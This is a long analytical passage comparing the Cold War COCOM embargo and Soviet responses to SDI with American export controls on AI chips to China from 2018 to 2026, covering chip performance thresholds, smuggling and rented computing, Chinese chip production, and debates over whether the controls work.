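Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. Gorbachev offered to halve long-range nuclear weapons and remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe. In return he wanted both countries to stay in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty for ten years and to keep SDI in the laboratory. In the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting*, Reagan accepts the ten years but insists on continuing the research, development and testing that the treaty allowed. They parted without an agreement,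 although both wanted to abolish nuclear weapons.

Reagan and Gorbachev described the Soviet demand differently. In *National Security Decision Directive 260*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, Reagan complained that the Soviet package was aimed at killing SDI. Gorbachev claimed publicly that he had not asked the United States to end the program, according to *Paper Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency*, published by the same office. His terms would have allowed SDI to continue but banned all weapons tests in space for ten years.

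Reagan also offered to share the technology once it worked. The National Security Archive (2006) reports that Gorbachev dismissed the offer as ridiculous because the United States would not share even milking machines. The embargo may have done some harm here, because Moscow had little reason to believe that a government still restricting exports of office computers would hand over its most advanced weapons research.

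The best evidence for the claim that fear of an arms race produced concessions comes from the preparations for the summit. According to notes by his aide Anatoly Chernyaev, Gorbachev warned on 4 October that without compromises the Soviet Union would be drawn into a race it would lose, because it was already at the limit of its capabilities. He was speaking of the next round of the arms race as a whole, in which SDI was important but so were new American missiles and bombers.

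Podvig nevertheless considers SDI an obstacle to disarmament. He finds no sign that Soviet leaders ever considered trading their missiles for limits on SDI, and thinks they wanted the limits so that reductions could go ahead safely. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev did offer cuts on condition that Reagan restrict the program, which looks like such a trade, but he wanted the cuts for their own sake. In January 1986 he had already proposed eliminating all nuclear weapons by 2000, and he repeated that goal in his instructions for the summit. SDI gave Reagan bargaining power, but he refused to use it, so neither side got the reductions.

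### Separating the missile treaty from SDI

After Reykjavik, Gorbachev still insisted that the two sides settle everything together, including SDI, but his position on testing had begun to soften. On 30 October 1986 the Politburo discussed allowing tests in the air and at ground sites, but not in space. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, thought this was a serious concession.

In February 1987, the physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had just released from internal exile, told a Moscow forum that SDI was a poor reason to hold up arms cuts. On 25 February Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev sent him a long memorandum arguing for separating the issues. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty 1987-2019* (2019) calls the memorandum the "single most powerful argument" for doing so. By the end of the month Gorbachev had offered a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles.

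He and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington that December. The Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States only 846, but the American missiles included the Pershing II, which was based in West Germany and which Soviet commanders feared could hit targets in the Soviet Union with very little warning. The United States had deployed 108 of them, and Moscow's A-135 system was supposed to stop no more than 35.

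The treaty placed no limits on SDI, so Gorbachev did not sign it to stop the program. When Reagan said in Washington that he intended to deploy SDI, Gorbachev told him to go ahead and added, "I think you're wasting money." He made his concession after becoming less worried about SDI, which is hard to explain if fear of SDI forced it. A defender of SDI could answer that Gorbachev hoped better relations would lead Congress to lose interest in the program. That is possible, but a concession meant to get around SDI would not be a surrender to it.

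Podvig believes that the countermeasures gave Soviet leaders the confidence to proceed. The dates only partly support this. When Gorbachev separated the issues in February 1987, he had the scientists' advice and work on countermeasures was under way, but there was no approved plan. The Defense Council did not receive the two programs until July.

Westwick warns against overstating the importance of the 1987 decision. Soviet negotiators continued to tie START, the larger treaty on long-range weapons, to SDI for another two years. Foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze dropped the condition in 1989, without the approval of the officials who usually set arms-control positions. By then American support for SDI was shrinking, and the program's managers had turned from lasers to small interceptor rockets that could not threaten targets on the ground.

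### Economic decline, ideas, oil or diplomacy

Scholars disagree about why Gorbachev wanted to end the contest. In a 2000 article in *International Security*, Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth stressed relative economic decline. If a country with half its rival's output grows by 1 percent a year while the rival grows by 3 percent, its output falls to about 37 percent of the rival's after 15 years, and keeping up militarily takes a growing share of it. They added that Western companies were increasingly spreading research and production across several countries. The Soviet bloc had no part in this and had to develop nearly everything itself.

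This argument gives the embargo more importance than most do, but COCOM was only one reason for the bloc's isolation. Soviet law did not let foreign companies own part of a Soviet enterprise until January 1987, and the ruble was not convertible. A Western chip-maker would have had little reason to build a factory near Moscow even if every government had allowed it.

In *Russia and the Idea of the West* (2000) and a later reply to Brooks and Wohlforth, Robert English argued that economic decline did not dictate Gorbachev's response. A generation of Soviet specialists had come to see their country as part of a wider European civilization, partly through contact with the West, and Gorbachev took up their ideas. Other Soviet leaders knew the same economic figures but preferred stricter discipline at home and a tougher line abroad. In December 1986, Gorbachev complained that his generals were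 "hissing among themselves" about disarmament.

Brooks and Wohlforth replied that ideas mattered, but that material pressure explains why those ideas prevailed and why so many conservatives went along with them. The two explanations are partly compatible, since decline can explain why Soviet leaders wanted a change, and ideas help explain why they chose to cooperate with the West. If English is right, the visits and exchanges that grew during détente may have influenced Soviet policy more than any refusal to sell computers.

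Yegor Gaidar, the economist who led Russia's market reforms in 1992, put more weight on grain and oil. Soviet farms could not feed the cities, so the government bought grain abroad and paid for it largely by exporting oil. In September 1985 Saudi Arabia announced that it would stop limiting production to support prices, and the price of oil roughly halved. Gaidar estimated that this cost the Soviet Union $20 billion a year. Moscow borrowed to cover the gap and eventually needed loans from Western governments, which would have been unlikely to lend if Moscow had used force in Eastern Europe.

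Gaidar's figure of $20 billion a year looks high. A fall of $13 a barrel would cost a country that much only if it exported about 4.2 million barrels a day. The Soviet Union sold far less for hard currency, because much of its oil went to allies on other terms. Gaidar may have measured the loss against the higher prices of the early 1980s. Even a much smaller loss would have been serious, and the drop in revenue came suddenly, while SDI was still mostly research.

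Schweizer credits the Reagan administration with encouraging the Saudi decision. The Saudis had a strong reason of their own, since they had cut production for years while other exporters took their customers. Neither directive mentions driving down the price of oil.

Matlock treats the end of the Cold War, the end of communist rule and the breakup of the Soviet Union as separate events. In his view, the two governments negotiated an end to the Cold War, in both their interests, before the Soviet Union fell apart. As a negotiator, he had reason to value diplomacy, just as engineers had reason to value SDI. The Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* reports that Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, always felt that the program had played some role in the Soviet collapse.

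### What the embargo added

Podvig and Westwick do not mention the embargo in their accounts of the Soviet response to SDI. The embargo would have mattered most if the Soviet Union had tried to build a similar system, which would have required powerful computers and sensors. The Soviet computers for Moscow's existing missile defenses were late. But the countermeasures the Soviet Union chose, which were spinning missiles, faster-burning engines and decoys, relied mostly on skills its rocket builders already had, so it avoided much of the competition in which its weak electronics would have hurt it.

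The embargo also contributed little to the fall in Soviet oil income. Reagan wanted controls on oil and gas equipment, yet Soviet oil production peaked in 1987 and 1988. Better Western equipment might have made production cheaper, but income dropped suddenly because the world oil price fell.

The embargo is more likely to have contributed to the long slowdown that made Soviet leaders want reform. Cappiello makes the strongest claim, that Western controls and the Soviet reaction to them deepened economic stagnation and hastened the collapse of communism. Her evidence comes from computer policy in the 1960s, two decades before the events she wants to explain. Computers were also only one part of the Soviet economy, which wasted steel, grain and labour. COCOM did not cause shortages of any of these. The embargo probably made the decline somewhat worse, but nobody has shown that reform would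 have come later without it.

The Soviet collapse is even harder to attribute to technology denial. Falling oil income, growing budget deficits and half-finished economic reforms left the government short of money and caused shortages in the shops. Gorbachev had also allowed contested elections, which gave nationalists and rivals such as Boris Yeltsin their own power in the republics. By then the West was selling Moscow more technology, including the six Control Data mainframes that Washington licensed in 1990.

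## American chip controls on China, 2018–2026

After COCOM closed, the United States kept arms and some sensitive equipment from China but let it buy most commercial chips. It began to tighten its controls in 2018. That year the Commerce Department cut off the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE from its American suppliers for about three months, and in August Congress gave export controls a permanent legal basis. Since 2022 the main purpose of the controls has been to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can use for artificial intelligence (AI), which American officials expect to have important military uses.

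### What the rules cover

An AI model is a very large set of numbers. Developers train it by having computers adjust those numbers while processing huge amounts of text and other data. This work is mostly multiplication and addition. Chips that do thousands of these calculations at once train models much faster than ordinary processors, and the American company Nvidia designs the leading ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, restricts sales of such chips and the servers that contain them to China.

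The Bureau also restricts high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked in layers beside the processor. Slower memory would leave an AI chip waiting for data much of the time. The Bureau also controls some chip-design software and many chipmaking machines. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. The American and Dutch governments have blocked sales of these machines to China since 2019, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. ASML's position is a chokepoint, a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that they can deny it to others.

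Most of these goods are made outside the United States. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and South Korean firms make most of the memory. The foreign direct product rule extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology. A Taiwanese factory that uses an American etching machine may therefore need an American licence to sell a chip to a Chinese customer.

### How officials measure an AI chip

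Officials rate an AI chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

A multiplication and the addition that follows it count as two operations. If a chip can work with numbers of several lengths, the highest result counts. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, performs about 148 trillion.

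H100: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

H20: 148 × 16 ≈ 2,370

Since October 2023, any data-center chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more has needed a licence for export to China. Nvidia's older A100 scores 4,992, just over the limit. COCOM's rating for computers was also based on bits processed per second, but the newer rules add a second test, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could combine many small chips that each fell under the limit.

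The H20 has a density of about 2.9 (its TPP of 2,370 divided by 814). The rules also covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 was just below the TPP threshold in the first case and just below the density threshold in the second.

TPP does not account for memory, which matters a great deal when people use a trained model. To produce each word or piece of a word, a chip has to read through the model's numbers. A model with 70 billion numbers of 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP, but it can read about 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with about 3,350 for the H100. For a single user, the H20 could therefore produce at most 57 words or pieces of words per second, and the H100 at most 48.

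### From Huawei to the global rule

In May 2019 the Commerce Department put the Chinese company Huawei on its Entity List, which names organizations that need a licence to receive American goods. TSMC could still make the chips Huawei designed, because its factories in Taiwan were outside the American rules. In 2020 the department extended the foreign direct product rule to Huawei, and TSMC stopped supplying it. Huawei turned to SMIC, a Chinese chip-maker with less advanced machines.

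The rules of October 2022 restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China as a whole. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them* calls them the biggest change in American policy on technology exports to China in decades. A chip needed a licence only if it exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia therefore slowed the connections on the A100 and H100 and sold the slower versions in China as the A800 and H800.

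A year later the Bureau replaced the connection test with one based on performance density. It also extended licensing requirements to 43 countries to catch indirect sales, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. A companion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), revised the equipment controls. Nvidia then released the H20 chip.

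In December 2024 the Bureau added controls on high-bandwidth memory and more equipment, along with two new foreign direct product rules. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* says the aim was to delay Chinese AI and impair China's own chip industry. The Bureau put another 140 organizations on the Entity List at the same time, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024).

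The Biden administration issued its last major rule in January 2025, a week before leaving office. It would have required licences for AI chips worldwide and capped the computing power that companies could sell to most countries. Businesses could get around the national caps by meeting security and human rights standards, according to The Japan Times' *White House unveils new curbs on exporting Nvidia AI chips* (2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It issued no replacement for eighteen months, and data center operators in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia kept buying Nvidia's best chips without a licence.

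### The H20 and H200 reversals

The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 by requiring a licence. In July it said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales. The administration also restricted chip design software in May and lifted the restrictions in July, during trade talks with Beijing. Chinese regulators meanwhile questioned whether the H20 was secure and discouraged companies from buying it.

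In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the United States (ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026)). The H200 has more memory than the H100 and computes as fast, with a total processing performance (TPP) more than three times the licensing limit. Under a January 2026 rule, officials consider license applications case by case. Exporters must show that the sales will not cause shortages for American customers and let an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

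The administration approved the sale of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to licensing data released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee. If all of them were H200s and all arrived, they would equal about a fifth of one estimate of China's computing power in 2026. But American officials described actual H200 shipments as minimal, and Beijing told its AI companies to hold off to protect Chinese chip-makers. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reported that China had in effect blocked imports of the H200, though large numbers were said to be sitting in Hong Kong.

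### Smuggled and rented computing power

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favors tighter controls, estimated in October 2026 that China's AI computing power that year was equivalent to 4.6 million H100s and would rise to 8.8 million in 2027, Mint reported. By its estimate, China rented about 1.1 million of the 2026 total (24 percent) from foreign data centers, got about 1 million (22 percent) from smuggled chips, and got the other 2.5 million or so from legal imports and Chinese-made chips.

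Chinese official figures make the last number plausible. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology counted 2,185 exaflops (billion billion operations per second) of AI computing capacity at the end of June 2026, according to ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026). If the ministry counts 16-bit operations, its figure equals about 2.2 million H100s. The match may be partly luck, since the ministry could have included some smuggled chips or left out some private data centers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes its own total as accurate only to within a factor of ten, because smuggling is secret and information on remote access is lacking.

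Estimates of chip smuggling have wide ranges because researchers must guess how many shipments went undetected. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, extrapolated from known cases to a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Using indictments and press investigations, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence that chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s had been diverted by the end of 2025. After allowing for undetected cases, it estimated a total of 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

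Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Kondi's *Covert Compute* (2026) identifies three routes for restricted Nvidia chips: transshipment through Southeast Asia, university purchases, and a $4.6 billion importer already under American scrutiny.

In December 2025 an American officer went to a Southeast Asian warehouse to check a company's Nvidia servers. According to an indictment, the company had sent at least $510 million worth of servers to China, and the officer saw dummy servers with stickers peeled off the real ones. The United States had eight officers doing such checks worldwide in 2025, one of them in Southeast Asia. It expected to have 20 by the end of 2026 and perhaps 65 a year later.

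Renting chips was simpler because it was generally legal until November 2026. Tencent rented top chips from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, used a cluster in Norway. 80,000 Hours recounts that in 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers and planned to fly home with the finished model.

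### The rule of November 2026

Export controls had not covered renting computers abroad, partly because American law treats an export as the movement of goods, software or technology. A customer in Beijing who uses a computer in Malaysia receives a service. The House of Representatives passed a bill to cover remote access, but Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported opposition from industry and foreign governments, and difficulty in defining which cloud services to treat as exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security instead attached conditions to the chips.

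Its new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data center anywhere in the world that will provide more than 12 million TPP to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also covers chips already installed, so a data center that later starts serving such a customer needs a licence too. The rule also applies to computing used to train models for Chinese companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

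Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) quotes a press estimate of 750. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train the 2024 model behind its famous $6 million cost claim. That would take about five months with 760 chips, and training a leading model now takes much more computing power. If the Malaysian engineers' servers held the usual eight chips each, they had 2,400 chips in all and would have been well over the limit.

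A Chinese company could still rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites, because the Bureau adds sites together only if they share work. Those chips would help it serve users but not train one large model, because the chips in a training run must constantly exchange results.

The Bureau also began requiring licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers likely transshipment points. Companies based in the United States are exempt but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) describes another exemption, for systems that recommend products or videos. Companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance develop advanced models alongside such services, so officials will have to establish how these companies use the chips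 they rent. The Bureau formally repealed the unenforced global rule at the same time.

Guidance issued on 1 December gave data centers that already served Chinese customers until 17 February 2027 to get permission. One operator had already abandoned a $49 million land deal in Malaysia, and Reuters had reported that the next flagship model from the Chinese developer Zhipu might slip into 2027. In *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Lin quotes a person familiar with Moonshot, another developer, as saying its major releases could go from six months apart to more than a year apart if it lost all foreign computing power. Industry officials expected some small data centers to smuggle their chips into China after losing their Chinese customers.

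In early December, Congress was considering a bill that would require AI chips to report their location. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Rhodium Group thought Washington would probably settle somewhere between strict enforcement and bargaining with Beijing over the controls.

### What Chinese factories can make

Huawei designs the leading Chinese AI chips, the Ascend line. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that this could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts Huawei at 5 percent of Nvidia in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Feith cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, 1 to 2 percent of American output in 2026. Huawei's production could grow even as these percentages fall. If Huawei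 doubled its output while Nvidia quadrupled its own, Huawei would drop from 4 to 2 percent of Nvidia's output.

Memory is the tightest limit. Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16 percent of its 2026 AI chips and relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes for the rest. CXMT, a Chinese memory company, has started making the generation of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean firms began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable.

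SMIC also gets far fewer good processors from each silicon wafer than TSMC does with comparable technology. Turning a wafer into a finished Ascend chip takes about eight months, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Without ASML's best machines, a factory has to print fine patterns in several passes, which takes longer and creates more chances for errors.

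China nevertheless plans to increase advanced chip production fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month. Huawei says its next training chip will be ready in early 2027, nine months ahead of schedule. The Institute for Progress had expected no Huawei chip to match the H200 before the end of 2027. Huawei may beat that forecast, though a chip can launch long before it is made in large numbers.

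### The gap between American and Chinese models

Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average, according to Epoch AI figures cited in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead because Epoch AI dates models by public release, and American companies often hold back their best models for months.

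The top American companies have about 16 times as much AI computing power as their Chinese rivals. The Institute for Progress estimated from past trends that this advantage alone should put them 13 months ahead, which works out to about 3.25 months per doubling of computing power. The actual lead is 6.5 months shorter, which the Institute attributes to distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. At that rate, distillation helps the Chinese companies as much as having four times as many chips would.

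This calculation depends heavily on the ratio of 16. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, says in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the United States has roughly seven times China's computing capacity. By the same method, a ratio of seven gives a lead of about nine months, and distillation would need to explain only two or three of those months. The two ratios may measure different things, since the ratio of 16 compares leading AI companies and Wang's compares whole countries.

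Distillation happens on a large scale. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, says Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. Beijing rejects accusations of malicious copying, and Moonshot says its Kimi K3 improved because its design changed. Anthropic believes new safeguards have cut the data that copiers obtain by 90 to 99 percent. This will test the Institute's explanation, because Chinese models should soon fall further behind if the explanation is right.

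Rankings based on users' preferences may miss differences between American and Chinese AI models that appear only in hard tasks. One such ranking showed a gap of only 2.7 percent in March 2026, according to a Stanford University figure cited in *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026). Moonshot claimed in July that Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models, but an American and British government assessment found it well behind in cyber capabilities.

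### Chips in military hands

Most published evidence of military use consists of purchases by organizations with ties to the armed forces. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists a state-owned telecommunications institute that ordered four A100s after the United States restricted their export to China. Shanghai Maritime University, which has also supplied a marine design institute, sought two A800s and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely. These are civilian projects, and a tie to the defense industry does not show that a chip ended up in a weapon. A House Homeland Security Committee report on Chinese models (2026) has an annex on Zhipu and the Chinese military's cyberspace force.

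Orders as small as four A100s, which together have about as much computing power as 1.3 H100s, are almost impossible to stop because a smuggler can hide the chips in an ordinary shipment. The controls could do more to limit military projects that need tens of thousands of chips or depend on the most advanced models.

### Are the controls working or backfiring?

Supporters of the controls point to the chip shortage in China. Tencent's president has said that the shortage will slow the training of the company's models, and Alibaba's chief executive has warned that his company's shortfall could worsen over the next two years. DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips delayed the training of one of its models, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. The Institute for Progress expects that about 65 percent of China's AI computing power in 2027 will still come from American-designed chips.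 The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200 chips would have given China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

Critics of the controls argue that American policy has helped create a Chinese chip industry. Huawei expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, when Nvidia's share of the Chinese market reportedly fell to zero. China's official AI computing capacity grew by 177 percent in the year to June 2026. American Affairs (2026) argues that Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment have matured and will dramatically affect the global industry by 2030. Jordamøn (2026) notes that after Washington spent years deciding whether to sell chips to China, Beijing now refuses them.

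Chinese chip production grew after the controls, but it is hard to tell how much of that growth they caused. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) claims only that the controls correlate with faster Chinese chip production. Beijing set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014, well before the controls. When it was offered Nvidia's H200, it chose to protect Huawei's market, so open sales might not have ended China's effort to make its own chips. But repeated changes in American policy gave Chinese companies good reason not to depend on Nvidia.

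Restricting sales of Nvidia's chips also helps Huawei, because Chinese customers have to buy from it instead, which brings it money and experience. But the restrictions on equipment and foreign memory keep Huawei from making enough chips for those customers. Both sides can therefore be right about the present, and their main disagreement is over how long the limits on production will last. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years through 2030, even if Chinese memory makers meet their targets.

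## Which lessons from the Soviet case apply to AI chips

Chinese chip factories, like Soviet ones, produce far fewer good chips than their foreign competitors, and the United States is again trying to keep them from catching up. But China trades with nearly every country and already leads in several industries, so COCOM's history is a good guide only where conditions are the same.

### How the two targets differ

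The table compares seven conditions that affect how well an embargo works. The last column shows which country each condition makes easier to embargo.

| Condition | Soviet Union | China | Easier target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade with the West | Warsaw Pact made up at most 10 percent of COCOM members' trade | Largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | Soviet Union |
| Absorption | Weak outside a few favored industries | Strong in solar cells, batteries and telecommunications, uneven in chips | Unclear |
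| Suppliers | Several for most machines and computers | One for the most advanced chip-printing machines, a few for AI chips and memory | China |
| Allied agreement | Shared military threat, weekly joint decisions | Separate deals, differing views of the threat | Soviet Union |
| Evasion | Theft, front companies, false papers | The same, plus rented computing, cyberattacks and recruits from foreign firms | Soviet Union |
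| Retaliation | Little beyond taking orders elsewhere | Limits on mineral exports and on access to its market | Soviet Union |
| Obsolescence | Slow for machine tools, faster for computers | Fast for AI chips, slower for chipmaking machines | China |

An embargo also costs the sellers, who have more to lose today than they did in the Cold War. The allies fought over trade with the Soviet bloc even though that trade was small. The chairman of SK Hynix, a South Korean memory maker, said of losing the Chinese market, "We won't be able to recover" (quoted by Lind and Mastanduno). China can also retaliate. It supplies most of the world's gallium, germanium, graphite and antimony, and it has repeatedly restricted exports of such minerals in response to American controls.

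Fast obsolescence helps the embargo, because a stockpile loses value quickly. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) describes rapid growth in the computing and memory performance of these chips. The H100 of 2022 is about 3.2 times as powerful as the A100 of 2020 by the performance measure used in US export licensing, so 100,000 stockpiled A100s were equivalent to about 32,000 H100s. Toshiba's milling machines, by contrast, could cut propellers for years.

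Lind and Mastanduno consider China the harder target mainly because its firms can use the technology they obtain, which Soviet factories often could not. But controls can also do more damage to a country that uses technology well, because it loses more from each machine they block. Suppose a country wants 100 machines and controls stop 60 of them. If its factories use one machine in five well, it loses 12 productive machines and gains 8 from the 40 that get through. If they use four in five well, it loses 48 and gains 32.

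China's success in other industries may not carry over to chips. Chinese firms now supply about 80 percent of the world's solar cell exports and a similar share of its lithium-ion batteries. They built the solar industry with Australian academic expertise and Californian venture capital, when foreigners were willing to help. That record shows they can learn from open trade, but it is weaker evidence that they can replace machines nobody will sell them.

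Most of the conditions made COCOM's task easier than controlling AI chips is today, but some matter more than others. Even a country with excellent engineers and many trading partners cannot buy a machine if its only maker refuses to sell it.

### Lists grow, targets evade and allies quarrel

Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from COCOM: export control lists expand, targets find ways around them, and allies fall out over enforcement.

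Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, promised strict controls on only a few technologies, a "high fence" around a "small yard". Lind and Mastanduno expect any such list of technologies to grow. Civilian and military technology overlap, so officials can always find a military reason to add an item. Presidents use controls to punish unrelated behavior, and members of Congress accuse them of weakness if they hold back. After a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in 2023, Washington added six Chinese aerospace firms to its Entity List. A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno that he had fought every day to keep the yard small.

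COCOM's own list doesn't fit this lesson well. It shrank by more than half during the 1950s because the allies wanted more trade, and in 1976 it was still far below its peak. The American list, however, kept growing. No allied committee can now trim American controls the way the allies trimmed COCOM's list, so the lesson may apply better today than it did to COCOM.

American controls have spread from chips to memory, machinery and rented computing. In 2026 the Trump administration also restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced AI models, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. But it also approved large sales of Nvidia's H200. Lind and Mastanduno, writing in 2025, expected the administration to keep tightening controls and did not foresee that it would extend them while granting more licences. They noted that it had reportedly traded looser chip controls for Chinese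 minerals, and warned that such bargains undermine the military purpose of an embargo.

Evidence that China evades the chip controls is plentiful but hard to total. Chinese buyers can set up a shell company in days, while American officials may need years to uncover it. Galeev and Sastry write that TSMC may have made millions of restricted AI chips for Huawei. These cases show that many chips get through, but not what share. Even if smuggling is thriving, China could have far less computing power than it would without controls.

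The parallel with COCOM is closer on allies. Washington negotiates with one government at a time, and Chinese firms have stockpiled machines in the time between an American announcement and the allies' own rules. Washington also gave TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix waivers to keep supplying their factories in China. A former Biden official said the Netherlands had agreed to restrict chip technology only "under significant duress". Paul Triolo, a technology analyst and critic of the controls, similarly writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that Washington dragged the Dutch and the Japanese into the contest.

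Pressure on foreign companies can also drive customers away from American firms. When the United States applied strict re-export rules to satellites, foreign manufacturers began designing American parts out of their products. The American share of the world satellite market fell from 63 percent in 1998 to 41 percent in 2005, a decline Lind and Mastanduno blame on the rules. Chip factories cannot yet do without American tools, but the chip rules give every toolmaker outside the United States a reason to try to replace them.

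Writers who agree on these problems propose different remedies. Marks (2023), in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, wants Washington to organize a new COCOM with real enforcement. Lind and Mastanduno advise against it, because a formal body would force countries such as South Korea to choose between their ally and their largest customer. They are probably right about a large organization, but the few governments whose companies make the key machines could prevent stockpiling between announcements by issuing their rules on the same day.

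### Did COCOM work, or only slow things down?

Galeev and Sastry write that COCOM "for all intents and purposes" worked, but their evidence supports a weaker conclusion. They describe widespread non-compliance, call enforcement the system's weak point, and note that only the United States controlled re-exports. By the end of the article, they call COCOM's results mixed despite nearly ideal conditions and advise modest expectations for the controls on China.

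Marks makes the bolder claim that export controls, along with NATO, may have been the key to Western victory. He recalls that visitors to Russia after 1989 found a society resembling America in the early 1950s. But that comparison covers shops, housing and roads as well as computers, so most of the backwardness it describes had little to do with COCOM. He also admits that the communist countries had largely cut themselves off from Western trade, which made the embargo easier to run.

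Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, says that even the best controls can only "throw sand in the gears" of China's effort. Lind and Mastanduno quote him as a warning that controls would slow China but not stop it. A supporter of the controls could accept that description and be satisfied with the delay.

Friction from export controls matters more if it recurs with each generation of chips. If American and Taiwanese companies release a new generation every two years and controls stretch China's cycle to two and a half, China falls two years further behind after four generations. If controls instead cause a single one-year delay, the gap grows by a year and then stops growing. The Soviet chip industry had to find or build new machines for each generation, so some of its friction recurred, although poor planning caused much of it.

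Several judgments that seem to contradict Miller's are compatible with it. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the controls have raised costs and uncertainty for Chinese developers, who have responded with models that need less computing. Even Foreign Policy In Focus' *The Chip War With China Is Failing* concedes that the controls delayed China's access to the most advanced manufacturing by several years. Whether that delay counts as a success depends on whether the aim was to stop China or to gain time.

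China's progress with few chips can be read in two ways. Lind and Mastanduno treat DeepSeek's 2025 model as a sign that scarcity may speed up Chinese innovation. But in an essay that year, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that DeepSeek's success made chip controls more important. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so it would benefit from stricter controls, but the logic is sound, because a rival that uses each chip well would gain more from having many.

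### What COCOM never faced

No Cold War supplier had a position like ASML's. The finest pattern a chip-printing machine can produce in one pass is roughly:

smallest feature = k × wavelength ÷ NA

NA measures how wide a cone of light the machine's optics collect, and k reflects the factory's skill. ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (billionths of a metre), and the best older machines use 193 nanometres. With k at 0.3 and typical NA values of 0.33 for the new machines and 1.35 for the old, the limits are about 12 and 43 nanometres.

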